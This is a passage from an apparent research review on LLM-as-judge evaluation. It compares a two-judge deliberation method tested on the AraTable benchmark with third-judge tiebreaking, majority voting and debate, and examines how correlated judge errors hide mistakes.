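Some models are easily persuaded by their own arguments. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude 4.6 Opus, acting as the adaptive persuader, changed 70 per cent of verdicts when arguing with another copy of itself, but 47 per cent when arguing with other companies' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, changing 19 per cent of verdicts with a copy of itself and 36 per cent with other companies' models. These conversations lasted up to ten turns and the persuader was trying to win, so the effect would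 presumably be weaker in ASD.

A judge may also follow only part of the instruction. In the 4.51 per cent example, 4O made no case for its peer's verdict. A team testing whether two-sided reasoning helps could start by checking how often the judges do it.

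## Does agreement between judges mean agreement with humans?

Because ASD never reopens answers on which the judges agree, it works only if the second judge is usually right where the first is wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models match human judgment when they agree with each other and when they don't. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their verdicts were compared with the most common answer among 100 people. When all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, their verdict matched the human answer 90.9 per cent of the time, but on the other 681 pairs the majority verdict matched it only 63.1 per cent of the time.

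Disagreement between the judges is thus a warning sign, but they were unanimous in 29 of the panel's errors, about a tenth of the total. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases.

Two judges agree more easily than nine, so a pair can hide a larger share of its errors. GPT-4o was wrong on 35 per cent of Kohli's pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 32 per cent, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59. These figures imply that Claude was also wrong on about 69 per cent of the pairs that GPT-4o got wrong, instead of the 32 per cent expected from unrelated errors. (With three possible answers, they could both be wrong and still disagree, so a comparison would have exposed some of these.)

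Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagreed, which makes the test harder than most of AraTable. But that difficulty doesn't fully explain the correlation between the models' errors. The average correlation was 0.39 overall and still about 0.3 on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer.

Adding many more models doesn't remove the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put 32 models through three tests of this kind. Based only on which answers they got wrong, the 32 models together provided as much information as about two independent voters. Li and colleagues also compared the models' mix of labels with that of 100 people. The whole panel came as close to the human mix as two to four randomly chosen people would.

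### How correlation hides errors

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe shared errors with a beta-binomial model. Each answer has its own probability $q$ that a judge will grade it correctly. This is close to 1 for an easy answer and close to 0 for one that misleads nearly every judge. The model draws $q$ from a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

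Here $p$ is the judges' average accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If $\rho$ is near 0, every answer has nearly the same $q$, and the judges make mistakes nearly independently of one another. If $\rho$ is near 1, almost every $q$ is close to 0 or 1, and the judges are almost always all right or all wrong about the same answer.

Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time. With $\rho = 0.5$, $s$ is 1 and the distribution is Beta(0.8, 0.2), which gives the right-hand column:

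| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 81.6% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 82.1% |
| Two judges are both right | 64% | 72% |
| Two judges disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Two judges are both wrong | 4% | 12% |

With independent errors, going from one judge to five adds 14 points of accuracy. With a correlation of 0.5, it adds two.

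The last three rows matter more for ASD. In this model, a second judge disputes a share $p(1-\rho)$ of the first judge's errors. In the example, that share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, so most of the errors never reach the second round. The correlated pair also disagrees half as often, so it looks more reliable, although each judge's accuracy is unchanged.

Yang and colleagues tested the model on panels made by running one judge several times. On LLMBar, a test built to mislead judges, its predictions of the majority's accuracy were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. A second run of the same judge would therefore be a poor peer in ASD, because at 80 per cent accuracy and a correlation of 0.95 it would disagree with only 4 per cent of the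 first run's errors.

One Qwen3 judge was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five. This is a weak test of voting, because independent votes make a judge less accurate if it is wrong more than half the time. The measured correlations are better evidence. The model also assumes that all the judges are equally accurate, so it can only approximate a pair like 4O and Qwen.

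### False claims that every judge accepts

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied the errors that language-model judges share in factual verification. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false copies by changing a number or swapping a name. Three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families then accepted or rejected each claim without a reference to check it against.

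Zhou and Lin counted unanimous mistakes only on false claims that GPT-4o had caught, to exclude claims that were too hard. All three models accepted the same 34 of the 214 claims with a wrong number. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 11. They also all accepted nine of the 286 claims with a wrong name, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

Zhou and Lin also tried a procedure close to an ideal version of ASD. Whenever the three models disagreed about a claim, they judged it again with a trusted reference, which eliminated false acceptances among these claims. The majority accepted 42.7 per cent of the claims with wrong numbers before the recheck, and the panel accepted 20.1 per cent afterwards. For wrong names, the figure fell from 11.9 to 3.5 per cent. The recheck therefore removed roughly half of the false acceptances for numbers and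 70 per cent for names. Even a perfect second round couldn't have removed the rest, because all three models had accepted those claims in the first round.

Rechecking every claim that the majority had accepted, including those no judge had disputed, removed all the false acceptances. This was an easy test for references, because each false claim differed from its source by a single detail. On scientific claims, the number of false claims that all three models accepted also fell from 10 out of 190 to zero, but individual models' errors remained somewhat correlated. Without references, a panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, unanimously accepted 21 of the same 190 false claims, about twice as many as the small models.

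AraTable's judges had reference answers from the start, so they probably shared far fewer errors than these panels. That fits with Qwen's totals after ASD, which would be hard to explain if the judges still shared many errors. But references can also make judges miss errors. When Zhou and Lin tested claims that contradicted themselves, the models accepted 1.3 per cent without references and 13.8 per cent with them. The models may have compared each claim with its source and missed the contradiction within the claim.

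The AraTable results may show a trace of shared errors. After ASD, Qwen's only remaining gaps were on Jais's answers about the model-generated tables, where it was three or four points too lenient. 4O was also two points too lenient on both versions of those answers. If both judges had accepted the same few wrong answers in the first round, ASD would have left this kind of gap. But the gap is between one and three answers per judge, so chance or a poor second-round decision could explain it just as well.

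4O's larger remaining gaps, five points on Jais's full answers in the other two datasets, probably have a different cause. Qwen's totals matched the raters' there, so Qwen probably judged correctly most of the answers that 4O still got wrong. If so, 4O had the chance to fix these mistakes but kept its verdicts.

### Do differently designed judges make different mistakes?

A team might try to avoid shared errors by choosing a second judge that works differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests this with Jev, a typed decision model that writes no reasoning. Jev and three ordinary language-model judges decided whether medical chatbot replies from the HealthBench dataset met given criteria, with physicians' verdicts as the standard.

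Jev made 92 errors. On those items, 55.8 per cent of the other judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with 27.5 per cent expected by chance. The chance figure accounts for each judge's own habits because it is based on how often that judge gave the same wrong verdict on other replies with the same criterion and correct label.

With only two labels, two judges that are both wrong must agree, so ASD would miss every error they share. If Jev were the first judge and one of the other three its peer, the peer would on average disagree with Jev on 44 per cent of Jev's errors, compared with the 72 per cent expected by chance.

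Jev's confidence wouldn't have revealed the missing errors either. On 12 of its most confident mistakes, the other three judges repeated its verdict 32 times out of 36, when 10 were expected. The physicians were unanimous on 11 of those 12, so disagreement among the humans can't explain the result. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, shared fewer of its confident mistakes with the same three judges (16 out of 36, when about nine were expected). A different design may help, but a team has to measure whether it does.

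Sometimes the rubric causes judges to make the same error. Han and Kim found an example while checking their judges on invented conversations. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the reply should fail, but then concluded that the criterion was "met" because the reply had failed it. Luna gave no explanation, so its error may have had a different cause. With these two as judges, ASD would have accepted the wrong verdict because they agreed on it.

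### Making judges agree more

In their main experiment, Han and Kim had a model rewrite the most disputed rubric clauses to test whether reducing disagreement brings judges closer to people. The five judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored items from the datasets SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench and USR (dialogue). Each judge received every item under six versions of the grading instructions, for a total of 129,770 requests. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, and didn't use human labels to choose or rewrite any clause.

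On SummEval, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.046 to 0.092. Agreement with the human experts changed by −0.007, with an interval of −0.037 to 0.021. (The second measure, Kendall's tau, compares how two sets of scores rank the same items, so the two changes aren't on the same scale.)

The interval includes a small improvement and a slightly larger decline, and Han and Kim warn against reading it as proof of no change.

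Agreement with humans was slightly higher on all three datasets when the model rewrote randomly chosen clauses than when it rewrote the most disputed ones, but none of these differences is statistically clear.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the judges' verdicts can show where a clause is ambiguous, but not which reading the human annotators had in mind. The rewriting may then lead all the judges to the same wrong reading. ASD's second round may have done the same in the 4.51 per cent example.

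This problem should be smaller when an answer is easy to check. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five language-model judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of scores:

| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
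| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the human raters did, but they agreed with the raters much less. On task quality, which depended on requirements that a judge could verify, the judges agreed with the raters almost as much as the raters agreed with each other. AraTable's questions should be more like task quality because they have short reference answers. But even on task quality, the judges agreed with each other more than with the raters.

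### Choosing the second judge

The fact that two judges come from different companies is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family. The three pairs with the most correlated errors all combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

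Models from one company can also differ. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges looked for the step at which an AI agent's work had gone wrong. Two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with GPT-5.5 or o3, although OpenAI made all four. Some of that difference was noise, because GPT-5.5 and o3 often changed their answers when asked again. A peer that disagrees at random puts some errors in the disagreement set, but also many correct verdicts.

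Picking the two most accurate judges may not be best either. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and tried replacing one or two members. In every dataset, they found a replacement that made the panel's errors more varied and raised the accuracy of its majority verdict by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These replacements swapped models ranked in the top six for models ranked 15th or lower. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones, and unlike these panels, a pair of judges in ASD doesn't vote. The result still suggests that a somewhat weaker model can be a better second judge than a strong one that repeats the first judge's mistakes.

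4O and Qwen may have worked well as a pair because they erred in opposite directions. On Jais's short answers about the other real-world tables, 4O began five points too strict and Qwen seven points too lenient. That 12-point gap means they disagreed on at least 18 of the 150 answers, which gave both judges a chance to correct mistakes. Two strict judges could have rejected many of the same good answers, leaving ASD far fewer disagreements to resolve.

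The first-round prompt can affect how many errors the judges share. When the prompt asked Kohli's models to reason before answering, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0 to 69.2 per cent. Rewording the prompt or reordering the labels made almost no difference. It may be safer to ask for only a verdict in the first round of ASD and for reasoning in the second, although this needs testing with a rubric and reference answers.

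The most direct way to choose a peer is to run several candidates on answers that people have already graded. For each candidate, a team can count how many of the first judge's wrong verdicts the candidate disputes, and how many of the correct ones. Disputes over correct verdicts matter because the first judge has to defend those verdicts in the second round. The team can then run ASD with the best few candidates and compare the final verdicts with the human ones.

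### Why less disagreement doesn't prove that ASD works

Alshaikh and colleagues want ASD to increase agreement between the judges and to reduce their disagreement with the human raters. A procedure can make the judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to the human raters.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, the second round could remove all 14 disagreements and leave both judges with between 82 and 96 correct verdicts, depending on how they settled the conflicts. Shu's debating judges likewise became unanimous far more often, but their accuracy barely improved.

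Alshaikh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing both judges' scores with human scores. A team that applies ASD to a new dataset without human verdicts can't make this comparison, and could mistake two judges adopting each other's scores for an improvement.

If people grade only the disputed answers, the team will learn whether the second round settles conflicts well, but will miss every error the judges share. People also need to grade a random sample of the answers on which the judges agreed from the start. If they check 100 of these and find no mistakes, the true rate of shared errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 answers with no mistakes.

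## Does it do better than voting, a third judge or a debate?

No published study seems to have compared ASD with a vote, a third judge or a debate on the same answers. The evidence on these alternatives comes from separate studies that used different tasks, models and standards.

ASD clearly beats averaging the two judges' first scores, an alternative that needs no second round and can be calculated from the AraTable figures that Alshaikh and colleagues report. On Jais's short answers about the other real-world tables, where the judges erred in opposite directions, their average would have been only one point too high. But on the two larger datasets both judges tended to be too strict with the other target models, and averaging can't fix that. Over all 15 sets of answers, the averaged scores would have differed from the raters' scores by about 2.6 points, compared with 3.9 points for the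 judges' separate scores before ASD and 0.8 after it.

### A third judge

When two human annotators disagree, a project often asks a third person to decide. Badshah and Sajjad (2025) did the same with language models in *DAFE*, a method they later renamed CLEV. Two models grade every reply, and if their verdicts differ, a third grades it and breaks the tie. The third model receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, but not the earlier verdicts.

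In the running example of 100 answers and 14 conflicts, a third judge that is right on a share $t$ of the conflicts brings the total to $82 + 14t$. The formula for ASD is the same with $q$ in place of $t$, so both have a ceiling of 96. A third judge therefore does better than ASD only if it decides conflicts better than a judge that rereads an answer it has already graded.

Badshah and Sajjad's experiment is the closest of these studies to AraTable. The judges compared short factual answers with a reference answer and marked each one true or false. Their verdicts were then compared with the majority verdict of three graduate students. The questions were in English and the models are old. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B graded every answer, and GPT-3.5-turbo broke ties.

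In all 16 comparisons (four datasets, each with answers from four target models), the three judges together had a higher kappa with the human verdicts than any single judge. On average, their kappa was 0.07 higher than Llama's alone.

The two main judges disagreed on up to 20.3 per cent of answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on up to 44.3 per cent on FreshQA, which asks about recent and changing facts. Badshah and Sajjad scored FreshQA by macro F1, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. Averaged over five target models, the judges Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, 0.73 and 0.77 separately, and 0.89 together. That gain is suspiciously large. If macro F1 were the same as accuracy, a majority vote of three such judges would reach only about 0.83 even if their errors were independent, and language models' errors seldom are. The two measures differ, so this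 is a rough check, but somebody should repeat the experiment.

Badshah and Sajjad may also have attributed some figures to the wrong dataset. They write that on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the third judge raised macro F1 from 0.729 to 0.866 and kappa from 0.467 to 0.773. But in their full results, each main judge alone scored at least 0.927 on AmbigQA, and the three judges together scored between 0.955 and 0.984. The quoted figures fit TriviaQA much better. On GPT-3.5's answers there, Mistral had a macro F1 of 0.730 and a kappa of 0.467, and the three judges together had 0.887 and 0.775. If the figures come from TriviaQA, they overstate the benefit, because Llama alone already had a kappa of 0.650 on those answers.

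GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only 0.401 on the same answers, which it had written itself. A tiebreaker evidently doesn't have to be the best of the three judges, as long as it makes different mistakes from the other two.

One of Mistral's mistakes shows why a new judge might do better than the same judge reconsidering. The question was which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles, and the target model gave the reference answer, Hermann Müller. Mistral marked the reply false on the grounds that Müller was the chancellor and the minister was Gustav Stresemann. A judge that relies on its own recall over the reference answer could easily repeat the mistake when it reconsiders. A different model probably wouldn't make the same factual error. But ASD's instruction to argue from the rubric might have led Mistral back to the reference answer.

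A third judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to $t$, because conflicts are usually harder than other answers. When Shu's seven judges first voted on 600 programs, the majority was right in 65.3 per cent of the 4–3 votes and 85.5 per cent of the others. If a third judge were right on 65.3 per cent of the 14 conflicts in the example, the total would be 91, only one more than judge A's original 90.

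A suitable third judge isn't always available either. *HistGramBench* (2026), a test in which models redraw historical mathematical diagrams, uses a third model to settle disagreements between two judges, but doesn't let a model judge others from its own family. This left only two judges for three of the tested models, and the two disagreed on 18 to 27 per cent of the facts they checked. The benchmark uses one judge's verdicts for these models. To show how much this matters, it also counts every disputed fact first as absent and then as present.

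Any team with two judges could report a range like that without further calls. But with 14 conflicts in 100 answers, the range for a target model's score would be 14 points wide, which is larger than the gaps of two to seven points that ASD is meant to remove.

### Voting

With true/false verdicts, a majority vote among three judges gives the same result as calling the third judge only when the first two disagree, because the third can't change the outcome when they agree. Having the third judge grade everything is mostly a waste, although the cases where it alone disagrees might help a team find errors that the other two share.

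Developers still use full votes with much stronger models than Badshah and Sajjad's. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority verdict of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It checked how often each pair of judges would tie without the third, and found that every judge cast the deciding vote in a meaningful share of cases. Gemini was the strictest judge, and the vote stops it from setting the score alone.

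Voting added almost nothing in the largest of these tests. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, on checking solutions to maths, science and general reasoning problems against reference answers. A program, rather than human raters, determined which verdicts were right. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right in 89.55 per cent of 64,824 verdicts. The best panel of three reached 89.61 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, and the worst of the ten panels reached 88.82 per cent.

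The choice of panels may explain why this result is so different from Badshah and Sajjad's. Their three judges came from three companies. Laddha and colleagues formed every panel from their five most accurate judges, which were three versions of Phi-4 and two of Qwen3. Each panel therefore included at least two models from one family, and these probably shared many errors.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that panels modestly improved consistency. Judges compared the same two answers twice, in opposite orders, and were consistent if they chose the same answer both times. A panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 6.7 per cent of the easier pairs, compared with 7.2 per cent for its best member. On the harder pairs, the figures were 24.5 and 25.0 per cent. A panel of weaker models gained more on the easier pairs, where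 its inconsistency fell from 13.3 to 11.6 per cent. A panel can choose the wrong answer both times, so these figures don't show whether panels are more accurate.

### Debate among judges

In a debate, judges read one another's verdicts and arguments, then give new verdicts, often over several rounds. The most favourable evidence comes from Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Seven copies of one model judged each question separately, then debated for up to ten rounds or until they all agreed. One of the tests used TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

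| Model | One judge | Vote of seven | Debate of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.8 | 62.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 | 53.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.5 | 72.0 | 74.3 |

Debate beat voting for three of the four models here, and in 12 of 16 comparisons across all the text-based tests. Most of the differences are small, and each TruthfulQA figure has a margin of error of about three points. The largest gain was on LLMBar, where Gemini's accuracy was 77.8 per cent with voting and 81.8 per cent with debate.

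Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that debate is more accurate than an initial vote, assuming that at least one judge starts with the right interpretation of the task and that the judges' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. These conditions evidently don't always hold. On BIG-Bench's reasoning problems, Llama was right 81.8 per cent of the time with a vote and only 74.0 per cent with a debate.

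Debate did worse in the other tests. Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise and revise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. The best debate among copies of Phi-4-mini was 0.69 points less accurate than a single copy, and the best among copies of Qwen3-4B was 0.77 points less accurate. The best debate between different models was 3.29 points less accurate than its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a true/false verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a judge that was right can switch to another's confident but wrong verdict.

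Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval, a debate system in which copies of one model play different roles, such as critic and scientist. Debate raised Qwen3-4B's inconsistency on the easier pairs from 12.9 to 33.4 per cent. With the larger Qwen3-30B, inconsistency rose from 18.0 to 26.1 per cent on the easier pairs but fell from 64.9 to 51.8 per cent on the harder ones. That fall is doubtful, because in the paper's main results Qwen3-30B's inconsistency on the harder pairs is only 41.3 per cent without debate, which is lower than the figure with debate.

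A debate can also make a later check useless. Before Shu's judges debated, replacing one judge's vote with the result of running tests on the program corrected the majority's verdict in 8 of 2,037 cases. After a round of debate it never did, because hardly any close votes were left, and by the third round every wrong majority was unanimous.

ASD could have the same effect on a third judge. If 4O and Qwen resolve a conflict by agreeing on the wrong verdict, a tiebreaker used only for the remaining conflicts will never review it. A team that wants to use both methods should therefore send the third judge the original conflicts. The third judge should also work independently. Shu cites an experiment in which a model read a whole debate and decided whether to overturn the majority, and only 42.7 per cent of its changes were right.

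### Two debaters and a judge

Debate can also mean two models arguing opposite sides while a separate judge picks the winner. Researchers developed this format so that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It could settle a grading conflict, with one model arguing that a reply is correct and the other that it is wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and the judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It didn't improve when a single model argued for one side (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after).

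Most language-model judges didn't benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, although that drop could be due to chance, and GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no clear change. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, while the people didn't. If this is right, debate would do little to help an AraTable judge, which already has the reference answer. It might be more useful when the dispute is over what a rule means, as with 4.50 and 4.51 per cent.

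In further experiments, language-model judges discussed the question with one another after reading the debate. Carro and colleagues first gave each judge a true or false belief about the topic, so accuracy started near 50 per cent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. But accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, discussed the question without having to agree.

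The difference came largely from how judges in the minority behaved. In panels of seven Claude copies, minority judges who were right gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it only 8.6 per cent of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. This is mildly encouraging for ASD, which paired models from different companies. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the gain may not have come from mixing models. ASD judges also don't discuss anything with each other.

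Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on fact-checking, using 121 disputed claims about COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing sources. Human judges who heard the debate improved in accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while those who heard a single GPT-4o adviser fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Language-model judges reached 69.8 per cent after a debate, or 78.5 per cent when the researchers gave them the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people.

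The adviser sessions resemble ASD in that the judge faced a single opposing view. When the adviser argued against their answers, participants corrected 75 per cent of the wrong ones and abandoned 51 per cent of the right ones. They could therefore tell good objections from bad ones to some extent, but 140 of the 223 objections were to right answers, and accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent. Unlike an ASD peer, the adviser took a side at random and argued for it.

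### What each method costs

The table shows the extra calls each method needs for a conflict between two judges:

| Method | What the deciding judge sees | Extra calls per conflict | Evidence on factual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | Both verdicts without their reasoning, the reference answer and the rubric | 2/3, with three conflicts per prompt | Mean absolute gap fell from 3.9 to 0.8 points on AraTable |
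| Third judge for conflicts | The reply and the reference answer, but no verdicts | 1 | Higher kappa than any single judge in 16 of 16 comparisons (Badshah and Sajjad) |
| Three-judge vote | The same as a third judge | About 7, if judges disagree on 14% of answers | Best panel 0.06 points above the best judge, on mixed reasoning tasks (Laddha and colleagues) |
| Debate among judges | The other judges' verdicts and arguments | 2 per round with two judges; up to 70 in all with seven judges and ten rounds | Better than a vote for three of four models on TruthfulQA (Hu and colleagues) |
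| Two debaters and a judge | Arguments for both sides | 7, with three turns per debater | People improved; language models had mixed results (Carro and colleagues) |

In the example of 100 answers and 14 conflicts, the two judges make 200 calls before any of these methods begins. ASD brings the total to 210, a third judge to 214, a two-round debate between the original judges to 256, two debaters and a judge to 298, and a full three-judge vote to 300. ASD and a third judge differ by only four calls, so the choice between them should depend on accuracy.

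Counting calls can also give the wrong idea of cost, because some calls are much longer than others. Laddha and colleagues limited their judges to 10 tokens for a quick verdict and 8,192 for a reasoned one. On maths problems, where the judge mainly had to match an answer, the quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of 13 judges. A third judge could reply with a single word, while an ASD judge has to argue both sides of three conflicts. The third judge might therefore be cheaper despite making more calls, unless it is a much more expensive model.

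AraTable would be a good place to compare ASD directly with a third judge. A third model could grade the 160 or more original conflicts, and human raters have already judged those answers. Qwen's totals after ASD matched the raters' on two of the three datasets, so a third judge could hardly do better on those two, but it might do equally well.

The test would be small, with only 160 conflicts. If ASD and the third judge gave different verdicts on a fifth of them, the test could reliably detect a difference in their accuracy on the conflicts only if it was at least about 10 percentage points. That is about 16 of the 3,075 answers, or half a point of overall accuracy, so a team would lose little by choosing the wrong method.

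## Does the correction carry over to other datasets and judges?

Alshaikh and colleagues ran ASD with one pair of judges, one rubric and one language, so the only direct evidence on whether it carries over comes from comparing their three sources of tables. Most of the remaining gaps are on Jais's answers. Converted from percentages to answers, they look like this:

| Judge and answers | Accepted by raters | Accepted by judge before ASD | Accepted by judge after ASD |
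|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Jais short, generated tables | 34 of 75 | 40 | 37 |
| Qwen, Jais full, generated tables | 34 of 75 | 39 | 36 |
| 4O, Jais short, generated tables | 34 of 75 | 35 | 35 |
| 4O, Jais full, generated tables | 34 of 75 | 31 | 35 |
| 4O, Jais full, other real-world tables | 46 of 150 | 22 or 23 | 39 |
| 4O, Jais full, Wikipedia tables | 191 of 390 | about 133 | about 172 |

4O also stayed two points too low on Llama's answers in both larger datasets. Every other gap rounded to zero. Alshaikh and colleagues write that deliberation "consistently eliminated" Qwen's discrepancies, but on the generated tables it removed only about half of Qwen's excess on Jais.

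### Explaining the leftover gaps

Qwen's excess of three answers in 75 is too small to distinguish from zero. Even if Qwen made no mistakes in the other direction, three errors would all fall in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The full answers don't add much evidence, because they contain the same underlying answers as the short ones.

Luck is a weaker explanation for why the errors are all on the generated tables. If those three were Qwen's only mistakes on Jais's 615 short answers, all three would fall by chance among the 75 answers about generated tables roughly once in 570 tries. Rounding could hide three more wrong acceptances on the other tables, but even then at least three of the six would fall among those 75 only about 3 per cent of the time. The generated tables may have been harder for this pair of judges, though three answers are weak evidence of this.

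4O's totals matched the raters' on the short versions of Jais's answers, so the five-point gaps between them on the full answers come from the padding. The Wikipedia gap is also too large to be due to chance, unless 4O and the raters still disagreed on about a fifth of the answers.

After ASD, padding made no difference to 4O's totals on the generated tables, but chance could explain this. Before ASD, 4O's totals for the two versions differed by only four answers. On the larger datasets, ASD removed a little over half of the padding effect. If ASD had a 57 per cent chance of fixing each such error, it would fix all four about one time in ten.

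A judge's fixed habits could also leave gaps, and Alshaikh and colleagues suggest that 4O's biases may have been harder to correct. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found evidence of such habits. Programs trained only on the text of rubrics could partly predict judges' verdicts without seeing any answers. Judges also often kept the same decision when the researchers reversed the answer or the criterion.

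But AraTable's judges used the same rubric throughout, so a habit tied to its wording should have had a similar effect on every dataset. Before ASD, 4O's scores were on average 5.4 points too low on the Wikipedia tables, 7.2 on the other real-world tables and only 0.6 on the generated ones. The target models' accuracy also affects the gaps, but it can't explain this difference, because the models' average accuracy on the generated tables was between their averages on the other two datasets.

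That leaves the possibility that 4O favoured the generated tables because GPT-4o had made them. GPT-4 drafted the questions for every dataset, so the questions can't explain a difference between datasets. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes family bias as overconfidence in answers from models related to the judge, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) uses "preference leakage" to mean bias caused by similarity between a judge and a generator. In AraTable, GPT-4o had written the tables, not the answers, so any such effect would be indirect.

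Qwen, which comes from a different company, was also more lenient on the generated tables. Before ASD, its average signed gap was 4.2 points higher on them than on the Wikipedia tables, and 4O's was 4.8 points higher. A family effect can't explain a shift that both judges show, but it might have added to 4O's, since 4O's shift is larger than Qwen's when the generated tables are compared with the other real-world tables (6.6 points versus 2.4).

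A shared cause seems more likely. The generated tables cover student results, salaries, monthly expenses, annual leave and product costs, so their answers may include more numbers, and the rubric's rule for numbers is unclear. Whatever the cause, shared leniency would weaken ASD. 4O was strict enough on the other real-world tables to contradict Qwen's lenient verdicts on Jais, but it was slightly lenient itself on the generated tables, where half of Qwen's excess remained.

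### New datasets and new judges

ASD could fail on a new dataset because the answers are different, or with new judges because they respond differently to disagreement. The AraTable results provide a little evidence about new datasets. After ASD, Qwen was closer to the raters than 4O on the Wikipedia and other real-world tables, but 4O was closer on the generated ones. A team that chose Qwen for its results on the two larger datasets would have had the slightly worse judge on the generated tables.

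The results provide almost no evidence about whether the correction carries over to new judges, because Qwen and 4O were always paired with each other. Qwen may have improved more than 4O because it is good at reconsidering, or because 4O's objections were more useful than Qwen's. Only a test with other pairs could distinguish these explanations.

Choosing a judge by its results on one dataset is risky. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges the same evidence for claims from three fact-checking datasets. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, FEVER 2.0 adds claims written to cause errors, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. A different judge did best on each dataset. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters scored 4 points higher than one with 9 billion on FEVER but 6 points lower on AVeriTeC. DeepSeek-R1 32B was right on 82 per cent of the FEVER claims but only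 48 per cent of the AVeriTeC ones. Each dataset had about 100 claims, so the smaller differences could be noise, but DeepSeek's 34-point drop is too large to be.

### A strict judge can become lenient

A judge's bias can also change direction. GPT-4o (4O) was usually too strict in AraTable but too lenient in a study by Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*. They built a chatbot and map that help residents examine evidence about proposed data centres. GPT-4o judged whether the retrieved sources supported each factual claim in the chatbot's replies, and pairs of researchers labelled 185 of the claims by hand.

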